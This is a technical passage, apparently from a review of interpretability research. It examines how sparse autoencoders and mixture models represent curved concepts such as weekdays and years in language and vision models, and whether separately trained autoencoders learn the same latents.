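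A region counted as mixed if images and text each made up less than 80% of its activations. LLaVA had no mixed regions at layer 8, 55 at layer 16 and 472 at layer 29. Qwen had 464 at layer 9, 61 at layer 18 and 128 at layer 27. The early peak fits Qwen's design, which feeds visual information into several early layers. One of Qwen's mixed regions responded both to pictures of polar bears and to text about them.

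Even at the highest count, more than 94% of regions belonged mainly to one kind of input. A purely regional description would therefore usually put a picture of something and a sentence about it in different regions. Templeton and colleagues found autoencoder latents in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the same concept in both images and text, which suggests that a shared direction can be the more compact description.

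Steering image activations towards text regions still worked. At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving image activations towards image regions scored 1.31 out of 2, compared with 0.23 for an autoencoder designed for vision-language models. Moving them towards text regions scored 1.24. In a small human evaluation of 80 outputs, the mixture had a median score of 1.64, compared with 1.43 for prompting and 0.31 for the autoencoder. Steering was less reliable in late layers.

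Kachko and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates could match inputs by meaning. For each of 1,000 object classes, they compared a photograph of the object with a picture of its written name. At layer 27 of Qwen, the correct match ranked first 14.9% of the time using raw activations, and 48.6% of the time using the mixture's responsibilities and local coordinates together. Accuracy on the same task stayed below 5% for LLaVA. The improvement in Qwen shows that the regions preserve relations of meaning that raw similarity can hide, but a good global change of axes might reveal them too, so the result doesn't establish that the relations are local.

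### The cost of combinations

The main difficulty for the local view is that an activation usually represents several things at once. Suppose that three concepts are active together and each has ten values that the model distinguishes. An additive dictionary can describe them with 30 latents, one for each value. If each region stands for one combination of values, the local description needs 1,000 regions. With a fourth concept, the dictionary needs 40 latents and the local description needs 10,000 regions. A mixture with 32,000 regions could therefore cover four such concepts but not five, which would require 100,000.

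Local coordinate coding has the same problem. The number of anchors it needs depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data rather than the high dimension of activation space, but when independent concepts add, so do their intrinsic dimensions. Three circles together have intrinsic dimension three, so at 23 anchors per circle they need 23³ = 12,167 anchors.

The k-means reconstruction errors reported by Shafran and colleagues are consistent with representations that vary along many dimensions at once. On a manifold of intrinsic dimension m, the squared error should fall roughly in proportion to K^(−2/m) as the number of groups K grows. Going from about 1,000 to 32,000 groups reduced the error by only 22–28% in three of the four layers (the errors for the fourth are too heavily rounded to use), which would correspond to an m of about 21 to 28. This estimate is crude because it ignores noise,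 but at that rate, halving the error would require more than a thousand times as many groups.

Bhalla and colleagues give a geometric version of the objection. They consider autoencoders that reconstruct an activation as a weighted average of landmarks, much like the anchors above. Suppose that two concepts have manifolds M₁ and M₂ in perpendicular subspaces, and that every activation is a point of M₁ plus a point of M₂. If the landmarks cover these sums to within ε, Lemma 1 of their paper states that every landmark P satisfies

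distance from P to M₁ ≥ (smallest length of any point in M₂) − ε

Each landmark equals m₁ + m₂ + r, where m₁ and m₂ are on the two manifolds and r has length at most ε. Points on M₁ have no component in the second subspace, while the landmark's component there is within ε of m₂. Every point of M₁ is therefore at least ‖m₂‖ − ε away from the landmark.

For example, a landmark for a Tuesday in April is at (0.62, 0.78, 0, 1), where the first two numbers give the weekday and the last two give the month. The nearest point on the weekday circle alone is (0.62, 0.78, 0, 0), which is 1 away. The landmark stands only for the combination of the two concepts. Averaging it with a landmark for a Monday in January changes both the day and the month, so one can't use this pair to change the day alone.

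The lemma is correct, but the separate concepts can still be recovered from the landmarks if there are enough of them and we know which ones to compare. Subtracting the landmark for a Monday in April from the one for a Tuesday in April leaves only the difference between the days. Averaging the Tuesday landmarks over all twelve months gives (0.62, 0.78, 0, 0), which is exactly the point for Tuesday. The lemma also assumes that activations are sums of points in perpendicular subspaces, which a defender of the local view may not accept.

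### Replies from the local view

A mixture of factor analyzers can also represent many combinations of features within one region, because each region spans several dimensions. The weekday and month circles together occupy four dimensions, so one region with four suitable loadings can represent all 84 combinations of day and month. Ten loadings have room for five such circles. The number of regions then grows only with the variation that the loadings do not capture. But a region that covers every combination is using fixed subspaces that add, as the additive view predicts. Dividing the space into regions helps only where the useful axes change.

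Many combinations also never occur in text, so regions have to cover only the activations that a model produces, which may be far fewer than the possible ones. But the mixture may fail on unfamiliar combinations. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that it can assign an unusual activation to the nearest region even when no region fits it well. An additive dictionary can describe a new combination as long as it contains the parts.

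The evidence on reconstruction supports this view less clearly than the combinatorial argument does. Bhalla and colleagues report that a mixture of factor analyzers explained about 55% of the variance in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, well short of the 85% they required of autoencoders in their main experiments. But they don't give the number of regions or loadings, both of which affect the result.

Shafran and colleagues got closer to the autoencoders when their mixture had 32,000 regions. Its squared error was 35% higher than the autoencoder's in layer 6 of Gemma and 18% higher in layer 22 of Llama, but 3% lower in layer 18 of Gemma. They write that autoencoders reconstruct better in every setting, which is inconsistent with their own figures. In layer 8 of Llama, the mixture's error was less than a fifth of the autoencoder's. This probably doesn't show that the mixture is better, because simple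 k-means also beat the autoencoder there by a wide margin, which suggests a problem with that autoencoder or its setup.

When a single region dominates, the mixture needs only the region's identity and ten coordinates to reconstruct an activation. It doesn't fully match an autoencoder with so few numbers, and Shafran and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the limit of ten coordinates. Allowing more coordinates per region would probably narrow the gap, but each region would then describe more of the space by itself.

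A description can be local within each concept and additive across concepts. Bhalla and colleagues suggest giving each concept its own group of landmarks, with weights that add up to 1 within the group, and then summing the groups' contributions. Weekdays and months would then need 7 + 12, or 19, landmarks instead of one for each of the 84 pairs.

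## How an autoencoder encodes a curved concept

An autoencoder could describe the weekday circle with a few fixed axes or with seven landmarks, one for each day. Both can reconstruct the activations well, so we can't tell from a low reconstruction error which one it has learned. Which one it learns depends on the sparsity rule, the encoder and the number of latents. For a circle, we can work out much of this dependence by hand.

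### The cheapest code for a circle

Take a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, with n decoder directions of length 1 spaced evenly around it. Neighbouring directions are δ = 360°/n apart. A point at angle φ past one direction lies between that direction and the next, and those two latents reconstruct it exactly with the values

z₁ = sin(δ − φ) / sin δ, z₂ = sin φ / sin δ

Their sum is the L1 cost of the point, which the loss multiplies by λ. It equals 1 when the point lies on a direction and is highest halfway between two. Averaged around the circle, it is

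mean L1 cost = tan(π/n) / (π/n)

| Latents | Highest cost | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.654 |
| 4 | 1.414 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 1.082 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 1.009 | 1.006 |

The reconstruction is perfect in every row, so any difference in loss comes from the penalty. Four latents are enough for perfect reconstruction, but eight lower the penalty by 17%, so the L1 penalty favors tiling. The benefit soon becomes small, because each doubling of the number of latents divides the penalty's excess over 1 by about four.

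The table starts at three because a circular concept that is present only some of the time needs at least three latents. Two non-negative latents can only produce points in the wedge between their directions. The earlier two-latent code for the weekdays avoided this limit by shifting the circle with the fixed vector b. But b is added to every reconstruction, so on sentences that mention no day, both latents would have to stay active at 1 to cancel it instead of turning off.

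In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a more general result for codes that can be negative. They start with perpendicular axes that already span a concept's subspace and assume the concept's points are spread evenly over a sphere. If λ is not too large, adding any other direction in the subspace lowers the average loss.

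This happens because the L1 penalty shrinks the code. With their loss, which halves the squared error, the best code falls short by λ in each coordinate. In a plane, the leftover error is (λ, λ), a vector of length 1.41λ along the diagonal. Slightly activating a diagonal latent therefore reduces the error term by 1.41λ per unit of activation and increases the penalty by only λ per unit.

Both calculations assume that the autoencoder finds the best code for every activation, which a one-pass encoder often can't do. As a point moves around the circle, a latent's score wᵢ · x + cᵢ rises and falls as a smooth wave. With more than four latents, the ideal value of each latent has a sharp peak at its own direction, which no smooth wave can match. If the ReLU latents are evenly spaced and identical apart from their direction, perfect reconstruction requires an average sparsity penalty of at least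 1.273, however many latents there are. A lower penalty is possible only with some reconstruction error.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. Autoencoders with 8 or 24 latents used the extra latents to divide the circle more finely than those with 4, and their total loss was slightly lower. An autoencoder could use dozens of latents on the circle before its loss levelled off.

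TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but a tight limit on active latents can force them to tile. If only one latent may be active for the circle, reconstructing every point to within 0.1 takes 32 latents, and to within 0.01 takes 315. If two may be active, four latents reconstruct it perfectly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that when a concept spans d dimensions and at most k of its latents may be active, with k less than d, the number of latents needed grows at least in proportion to

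(1/ε)^((d−k)/k)

as the permitted error ε shrinks. They caution that their L1 result does not show what TopK training prefers when the limit is loose enough.

Dalili and Mahdavi also trained TopK autoencoders on synthetic activations with known subspaces and counted the latents that made up 90% of the contribution to each subspace. With 64 latents active per input, a 16-dimensional concept used about 32 latents. Halving the number active to 32 raised that count to about 647, while the count for a four-dimensional concept stayed near 8. The counts of 32 and 8 are twice the dimension, as we would expect if each axis had one latent for each of its two directions.

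### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Compact capture requires one fixed group of latents, no larger than the embedding dimension. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of the alternative, tiling:

- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch of the curve, and distant points have almost no active latents in common. Seven latents for the seven days would be an example. A longer curve needs more latents, even if its embedding dimension is the same.
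- In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually along the curve. Neighbouring points share many latents, but no small group accounts for the whole concept. The total is often about ten times the embedding dimension.

An autoencoder can reconstruct a concept accurately whether it shatters or dilutes it. Bhalla and colleagues consider dilution the bigger obstacle to interpretation. A person can label a shattered concept one stretch at a time, but diluted latents overlap without any obvious organisation.

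The regimes also differ in which latents are active together. Bhalla and colleagues estimate a coupling for each pair of latents, controlling for how often each one is active and for the other latents. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. They expect mostly positive couplings in compact capture, mostly negative ones in shattering and a mixture in dilution.

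The four-latent code with directions east, north, west and south doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. East minus west and north minus south give the same two ambient coordinates everywhere. But the code uses four latents for an embedding dimension of two, and east and west are never active together. Keeping only the east and north latents loses the negative half of each coordinate, so the partial reconstruction explains only 50% of the variance.

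This code would not meet the strict definition of compact capture, even though it provides the global coordinates that the definition is meant to identify. If latents are non-negative, a fairer limit on their number would be twice the embedding dimension.

### The conditions for compact capture

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a theorem about when compact capture is possible. Suppose that a concept lies in a flat subspace of dimension k, and let μ again be the largest dot product between any two decoder directions, ignoring sign. The theorem has three conditions:

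1. The dictionary contains a group of exactly k latents whose directions span the subspace.
2. μ < 1/(2k − 1).
3. The autoencoder reconstructs every point of the concept to within ε.

The group then reconstructs the whole concept by itself, with an error of at most a constant times ε. The second condition, called incoherence, requires μ to be below 1/3 for a circle and below 1/5 for a sphere. It applies to the whole dictionary, so one pair of similar latents for an unrelated concept is enough to violate it.

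The first condition assumes that a suitable group of latents exists, which is much of what we want to find out. The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised one called orthogonal matching pursuit. This method picks the latent that best matches the activation, removes the part that the chosen latents explain, and repeats the search on the remainder. A trained encoder chooses latents in a single pass, so it may choose a different group.

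The theorem also can't cover the simplest way for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, whose codes are non-negative, to encode an occasional circle. The proof shifts the concept to the origin and then allows the k latents to take negative values. Without negative values, a circle at the origin needs at least three latents in its plane. Any three directions in a plane include two with a dot product of at least 0.5 in absolute value, which is above the theorem's limit of 1/3.

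So the result shows that a good dictionary and a good search procedure would be enough for compact capture, but not that training produces either one.

### A test on known shapes

To see what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues made synthetic data from 48 manifolds, with six variants of each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat disks and line segments. They scaled all the manifolds to the same typical size, placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space, and summed points from four random manifolds to make each observation. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents on 2 million observations, using limits of 3 to 25 active latents.

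For each manifold, the partial reconstruction test used as many latents as the manifold's embedding dimension. The score was highest when the limit on active latents was near four, the number of manifolds in each observation. Unrelated manifolds shared latents when the limit was lower, and many redundant latents were active at each point when it was higher, an effect called dilution.

Goodfire's article describes dilution as conceptually between shattering and compact capture, because points share some of their latents but not all. As the limit on active latents rises, though, shattering comes first, then compact capture, then dilution. A TopK autoencoder has to fill its quota of active latents, and its loss doesn't penalise extra ones, such as the eight left over when a circle needs only two of ten.

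The peak near four active latents is hard to interpret as full compact capture. The eight types have embedding dimensions from one to four, with an average of 2.6, so four manifolds together have about 10.5 dimensions. An autoencoder with four active latents has only one per manifold on average, and one latent can't give a position on a sphere. In another part of the same study, groups of latents separated most clearly at limits of about 8 to 16, which fits the 10.5 dimensions better. The peak therefore shows only which of the tested limits scored highest.

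The setting was also fairly easy. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so they could just fit into the 128-dimensional space without overlapping, although their random placement makes them overlap somewhat. Even two latents per dimension would use only 252 of the 512 latents. If training tends to move away from compact capture when the quota is too large even here, we should expect the same in a language model, where the number of active concepts varies from token to token and nobody knows the right quota.

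### How many latents a concept can absorb

Tiling could also reduce the number of concepts that a dictionary covers, because latents spent on one curve are not available for others. Michaud and colleagues model this as a problem of allocation. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then

p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

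where pᵢ is how often feature i is present, nᵢ is how many latents it has, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the remaining loss on it. Training has to divide N latents between the features so that this sum is as small as possible.

If every feature is either present at strength 1 or absent, a feature has loss 1 without a latent and loss λ with one. Additional latents don't reduce the loss further. An autoencoder with N latents therefore learns the N most common features, and a larger dictionary adds rarer ones.

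A manifold can keep using more latents. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature falls as n^−β. A large α means that rare features are very rare. A small β means that the loss on a manifold keeps falling slowly as it gets more latents. The best allocation gives feature i a number of latents proportional to i^−(1+α)/(1+β), which leads to two regimes:

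| | α less than β | β less than α |
|---|---|---|
| Features found with N latents | Proportional to N | Proportional to N^((1+β)/(1+α)) |
| Loss falls as | N^−α | N^−β |
| Main use of additional latents | Learning rarer features | Tiling common manifolds more finely |

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many features. Even one manifold can take up most of the latents. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which only the most common feature was a manifold, with β far below α, and every other feature needed just one latent. An autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

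A circle would absorb far fewer latents. With λ at 0.1 and the ideal code, a 25th latent lowers the loss on the circle by about 0.000045, while the first latent for a new feature lowers that feature's loss by 0.9. The 25th latent is therefore worthwhile only if the next undiscovered feature is at least about 20,000 times rarer than the circle. Higher-dimensional surfaces can absorb many more latents. When Michaud and colleagues trained autoencoders on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05.

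However, tiling stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the centre. With distances between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off once there were about twice as many latents as dimensions in the subspace, for both ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. Michaud and colleagues think the latents then formed ordinary axes, with one latent for each direction of each axis. They say this is probably the strongest argument against harmful tiling in practice.

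The encoder is a plausible reason for this. To be active on less than half of a circle, a ReLU latent needs a threshold, and a threshold that suits one radius is wrong for others. For example, a latent that turns on within 45° of its direction at radius 1 turns on within 69° at radius 2 and never turns on at radius 0.5. A latent with no threshold covers the same half of the circle at every radius, but adding more such latents doesn't lower the L1 penalty.

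Real concepts vary in radius, as the weekday results from GPT-2 and Llama showed, but uncertainty between two days reduced the distance from the centre by only about a quarter. This variation is much smaller than the fourfold range in the toy data, so it may not be enough to prevent tiling. Real curves can also ripple through many dimensions, and Michaud and colleagues are unsure how that would affect the result.

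They leave open which regime real autoencoders are in, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. They make two rough estimates of α. The first, 0.07 to 0.34, comes from the exponents of language model scaling laws and assumes that those laws reflect how often features occur. For the second, they measured how quickly activation frequency falls from common latents to rare ones in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2. They found exponents of −0.57 and −0.74 and inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is −(1+α), so the measured exponents would make α negative.

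Michaud and colleagues also looked for fine tiling in the decoder directions, since tightly packed latents should have neighbours that point almost the same way. In some Gemma Scope autoencoders, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In the one autoencoder they examined closely, those neighbours never activated across a sample of more than 250 million tokens, so they were not tiling anything. An autoencoder for the image model InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates.

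This makes extreme tiling in Gemma less likely, but it gives little evidence about moderate tiling. Neighbouring latents spaced evenly around a circle reach a similarity of 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them. With seven weekday latents, the similarity between neighbours would be 0.62, too low to stand out.

### Days, years and temperatures in Llama

The most direct evidence comes from sparse autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, each with 32,768 or 65,536 latents. For all but the L1 autoencoders, the sparsity settings allowed about 64, 128 or 256 latents to be active at once.

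Bhalla and colleagues then repeated the partial reconstruction test on the curves and lines that represent days, years, colours and other concepts in the model. The variance explained rose as they included more latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. They conclude that current autoencoders do not achieve compact capture and are in the dilution regime.

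This is good evidence against capture in the strict sense, but part of the result could be due to non-negative codes, with which even a perfect set of axes may need twice as many latents as the embedding dimension. The selection method could exaggerate the shortfall, because it chooses latents by how much variance their directions could explain and then removes that variance. Once it has chosen the east latent, the west latent appears to add nothing, although the reconstruction needs both. The published curve also averages over concepts and architectures, so it could hide a concept or type of autoencoder that does better.

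The activity of individual latents is more convincing evidence. Many of the top latents responded to a limited stretch of the curve for years, and these stretches overlapped. Most autoencoders had some latents that carried information about the decade and others that responded to the final digit, activating once every ten years. Neither kind works like an axis of a fixed subspace, whose value should change with position along the whole curve.

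The final-digit latents are not local in the usual sense, though, because a latent for years ending in 7 activates at about 20 separate places across two centuries. Ten such latents and 20 decade latents could together identify each of 200 years, which takes 30 latents instead of 200. However, the final-digit latents may represent the digit itself and not a position in time. Bhalla and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, so if the tokeniser separates the final digit from the rest of the year, we would expect latents for that digit even without a curve.

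For the weekdays, they sampled points around the curve and coloured each one by its most active latent. The resulting regions matched individual days. That match is more informative than the existence of regions, which appear in any map of this kind because some latent has to be the most active at each point. Even the four-latent code, which provides fixed axes, would divide the plane into four regions.

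Goodfire's example of temperature has a similar ambiguity. One latent, labelled as cold weather and its effects, activates at one end of the curve, and another, labelled as extreme heat, activates at the other. They could be two local detectors, or they could be the two halves of a single axis, because one non-negative latent can't represent departures from an average temperature in both directions.

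The Llama results make tiling the better description of these autoencoders, especially for years. They don't show that the model's own representations are local. All five kinds of autoencoder use latents with a single direction, and none of their losses rewards using the same group of latents across a whole concept. The L1 loss favours finer divisions, and the others don't penalise redundant latents as long as the autoencoder stays within its limit on active latents.

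### Objectives that keep a concept together

A training objective can remove the reward for splitting a circle by applying sparsity to groups of directions. Each group has several coordinates, which may be negative, and the autoencoder keeps only the groups with the largest norms. Suppose one group contains the two axes of the weekday plane. Its coordinates are cos θ and sin θ, so its norm is 1 on every day. Splitting the circle among several groups would therefore not reduce the number of groups active at once. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) describes this selection as sparse across concepts but dense within each one.

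Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call such methods block-sparse featurizers. They tested three versions on synthetic sums of manifolds, matching each manifold to the group whose activity best predicted the manifold's presence. The matched groups reconstructed 93–97% of the variance, compared with about 53% for a TopK autoencoder. The measure favours groups, since a single direction can't reconstruct a curved manifold however well it is trained. The mixture of factor analyzers scored only 38%, but it assigns each observation to one region, so sums of manifolds are close to its worst case. Adding the contributions of its subspaces instead of averaging them raised the score to 88%.

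Fel and colleagues also revisited InceptionV1, where single neurons and autoencoder latents each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. One group with 16 dimensions was active for every orientation and reconstructed the full loop. Only 59% of its variance lay in the plane of a simple circle, but adding the planes of two faster waves brought the total to 89%. This shape resembles the rippling curves that Karkada and colleagues predict for the months of the year.

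They conclude that the splitting comes from the autoencoder, not the network. Their experiment shows that one fixed subspace can describe the whole concept, but the grouping partly reflects the method, which is built to return groups just as an ordinary autoencoder is built to return single directions. A comparison of description lengths gives more independent support. On the image model DINOv3, codes with groups of two to four dimensions took fewer bits than codes with single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity they tested. Their evidence from real networks covers only image models.

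Dalili and Mahdavi trained an autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 Small with 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. For each of ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, colours and countries, they chose the group that best detected the family and used its coordinates to predict which member was present. The predictions were correct 86.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best ordinary autoencoder using up to six latents. A single group therefore held more information about position within a family than the ordinary latents did.

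Despite the improvement, replacing GPT-2's activations with the new autoencoder's reconstructions damaged its predictions about three to four times as much as using the ordinary autoencoders' reconstructions, although the damage was small in both cases. The groups also scored lower on an automated test of how well written descriptions predict activity, at 83.2% compared with 86.3–88.4%.

A group may hold only part of a concept, or several related concepts. In Mistral 7B, a single group held the months in a ring in calendar order. Removing its subspace from the activation reduced the probability that the model would name a month from 86.1% to 40.9%, so the group affects the model's output, but much of the relevant information appears to lie elsewhere. In GPT-2, one six-dimensional group responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region, so these concepts seem to share a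 subspace rather than each having a separate one.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that their objective puts a concept into a single group if the concept is spread evenly over a sphere and nothing else is present. They have no such proof for activations that contain several concepts, where a one-pass encoder must also pick the right groups.

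## Whether separately trained autoencoders agree

If an autoencoder's latents were the model's own coordinates, retraining it from a different random start should produce the same latents. A concept that lies on a circle is a simple reason to doubt this.

### Rotating the dictionary

Take an autoencoder that encodes a circle well, and measure all positions from its fixed vector b, at the circle's centre. Let R be a rotation of the circle's plane that leaves all perpendicular directions alone. Now replace every encoder row wᵢ with Rwᵢ and every decoder direction dᵢ with Rdᵢ. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product, so

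(Rwᵢ) · (Rx) + cᵢ = wᵢ · x + cᵢ

The rotated autoencoder therefore gives the point Rx the same code that the original gave x. Its reconstruction is Rx̂, which is as far from Rx as x̂ was from x. In L1, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, sparsity depends only on the code, so the rotated autoencoder's loss at Rx equals the original's loss at x. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, whatever else the activation contains, the average loss is the same for every angle of rotation. Infinitely many dictionaries are then equally good, and which one training finds depends on the random initialization.

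If the seven days are evenly spaced and equally common, only rotations by a multiple of 51.4° map the days onto one another. Rotating the dictionary by other angles can change the L1 penalty, by an amount that depends on the number of latents. With one latent per day, the ideal code has an L1 penalty of 1 when the latents point at the days and 1.11 when every day falls halfway between two latents. With the four-latent code, the average penalty only ranges from 1.268 to 1.276 as the dictionary rotates. The data therefore fix the directions of the seven local detectors but leave the four axes almost free to rotate. Because local detectors can be easier to reproduce than a set of axes, agreement between runs is not by itself evidence of global coordinates.

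A TopK autoencoder doesn't have even this weak preference for certain angles. If it can use two latents at once for the circle, four axes reconstruct every point perfectly however the axes are rotated and however unevenly the days are spaced.

### Changing only the random seed

Latents come in no particular order, so comparing two dictionaries requires pairing their latents first. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. They ran it separately on the encoder rows and the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

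Two TopK autoencoders trained on the same MLP of the language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. Their training used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the overlap was 30%. These matches are not due to chance, because among 131,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the one closest to a given direction typically has a similarity below 0.1.

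Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted the latent's activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss patterns that people would recognise.

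The share of latents that appeared in only one autoencoder fell as more were added, but was still about 35% with nine. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would remain unmatched however many runs were added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

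Separately trained autoencoders also disagree outside language models. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve differential equations and found a mean similarity of about 0.35 between matched directions.

A similarity of 0.7 is a lenient standard. In the four-latent code for a circle, every direction in the plane is within 45° of a latent, which means a similarity of at least 0.71. The code would therefore match any rotated copy of itself, and the test would not detect the ambiguity. In three dimensions, a latent at each end of each axis gives six latents, and a diagonal direction has a similarity of only 0.58 to the nearest one, so rotations can show up as disagreement.

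Papers also count matches differently. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) ignores the sign of the similarity, so it counts two opposite directions as a match, even though a non-negative latent can't represent the direction opposite its own.

A more informative test compares what matched latents do. Li (2026) ran this test on two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li subtracted one latent's contribution from a layer's activations, ran the rest of the network and recorded the change in its output, then did the same with the matching latent from an autoencoder trained with another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.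 No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or used a second autoencoder whose decoder directions stayed random.

Li also calculated a version of this error at the layer itself:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activity across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. This version mispredicted the full test's result for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images.

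The error is at least 1 − (cρ)² for any value of r. Two latents whose directions have a similarity of 0.7 have an error of at least 0.51 even if they always activate together, which is twice what Li allows. They would need a similarity of at least 0.87 to meet Li's limit. Figures such as 30% and 42% may therefore overstate how many latents are interchangeable.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

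Feature splitting happens when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary, as in the base64 example. Larger dictionaries also add new information, as the stitching tests showed. When Leask and colleagues compared their two smallest GPT-2 autoencoders, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents (43%) had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of these 657 activated on "make sure", and the nearest directions in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

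Leask and colleagues moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288. At each stage they added the new latents one at a time, then swapped groups of old latents for their closest counterparts in the next dictionary. Both kinds of step improved the reconstruction on average, so the dictionaries are closely related.

Researchers tested whether the latents of a large dictionary are atomic by training a second sparse autoencoder on the first one's decoder directions instead of on activations. This meta-autoencoder described 49,152 directions with 2,304 latents, using about four for each direction. It broke the direction of an Albert Einstein latent into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time,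 compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found do not fully reconstruct the latents. Even a successful decomposition would not show which parts belong to the model itself. For example, a meta-autoencoder could rebuild the seven weekday directions from four axes in their plane, but the angle of those axes would be arbitrary.

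Feature absorption is a different problem. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The general latent may fail to activate on "lion" because the specific latent has absorbed its role.

Training favours a "lion" latent that also represents "starts with L", because this lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. Every "lion" starts with L, so the activation contains the sum of both directions. Representing it with two separate latents gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent pointing along the sum needs a value of only 1.41, and the "starts with L" latent can stay at zero. In a TopK autoencoder, the same change frees one of the k active latents to represent something else. The "starts with L" latent then has exceptions that nobody would guess from its description,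 so it isn't a reliable coordinate for its feature.

Paulo and Belrose doubt that runs disagree mainly because they absorb different words. Absorption becomes more common when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but both changes made their runs agree more. They also found no absorption in their own autoencoders, although researchers had mostly used the available test on a different part of the model.

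### Stable and unstable latents

Comparing two runs shows only whether a latent reappeared once. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated each latent's probability of reappearing by training 96 TopK autoencoders that differed only in their initial weights. Each had 16,384 latents and was trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

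On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, probably in part because only the decoder directions had to match. Gerasimov and colleagues also compared several types of autoencoder on the same layer:

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
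|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully explain the L1 autoencoders' stability. The L1 autoencoder with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as the TopK one with 32, but has about a ninth as many unstable latents. The reason may be that, as with the circle, an L1 penalty can be lower for some rotations than for others, whereas a TopK limit that leaves enough latents for the concept allows all rotations equally. When the training data was increased to 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable.

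Most of the reconstruction depends on the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of latents, taking four times as many unstable ones as stable ones. This more than made up for the difference in how often they activate, which averages 0.18% of tokens for unstable latents and 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

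Typical unstable latents detected spellings, such as words that start with "Tor", while typical stable ones detected phrases, such as "so as to". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 distinguished the two groups with 88% accuracy using only these descriptions, though on only 100 examples.

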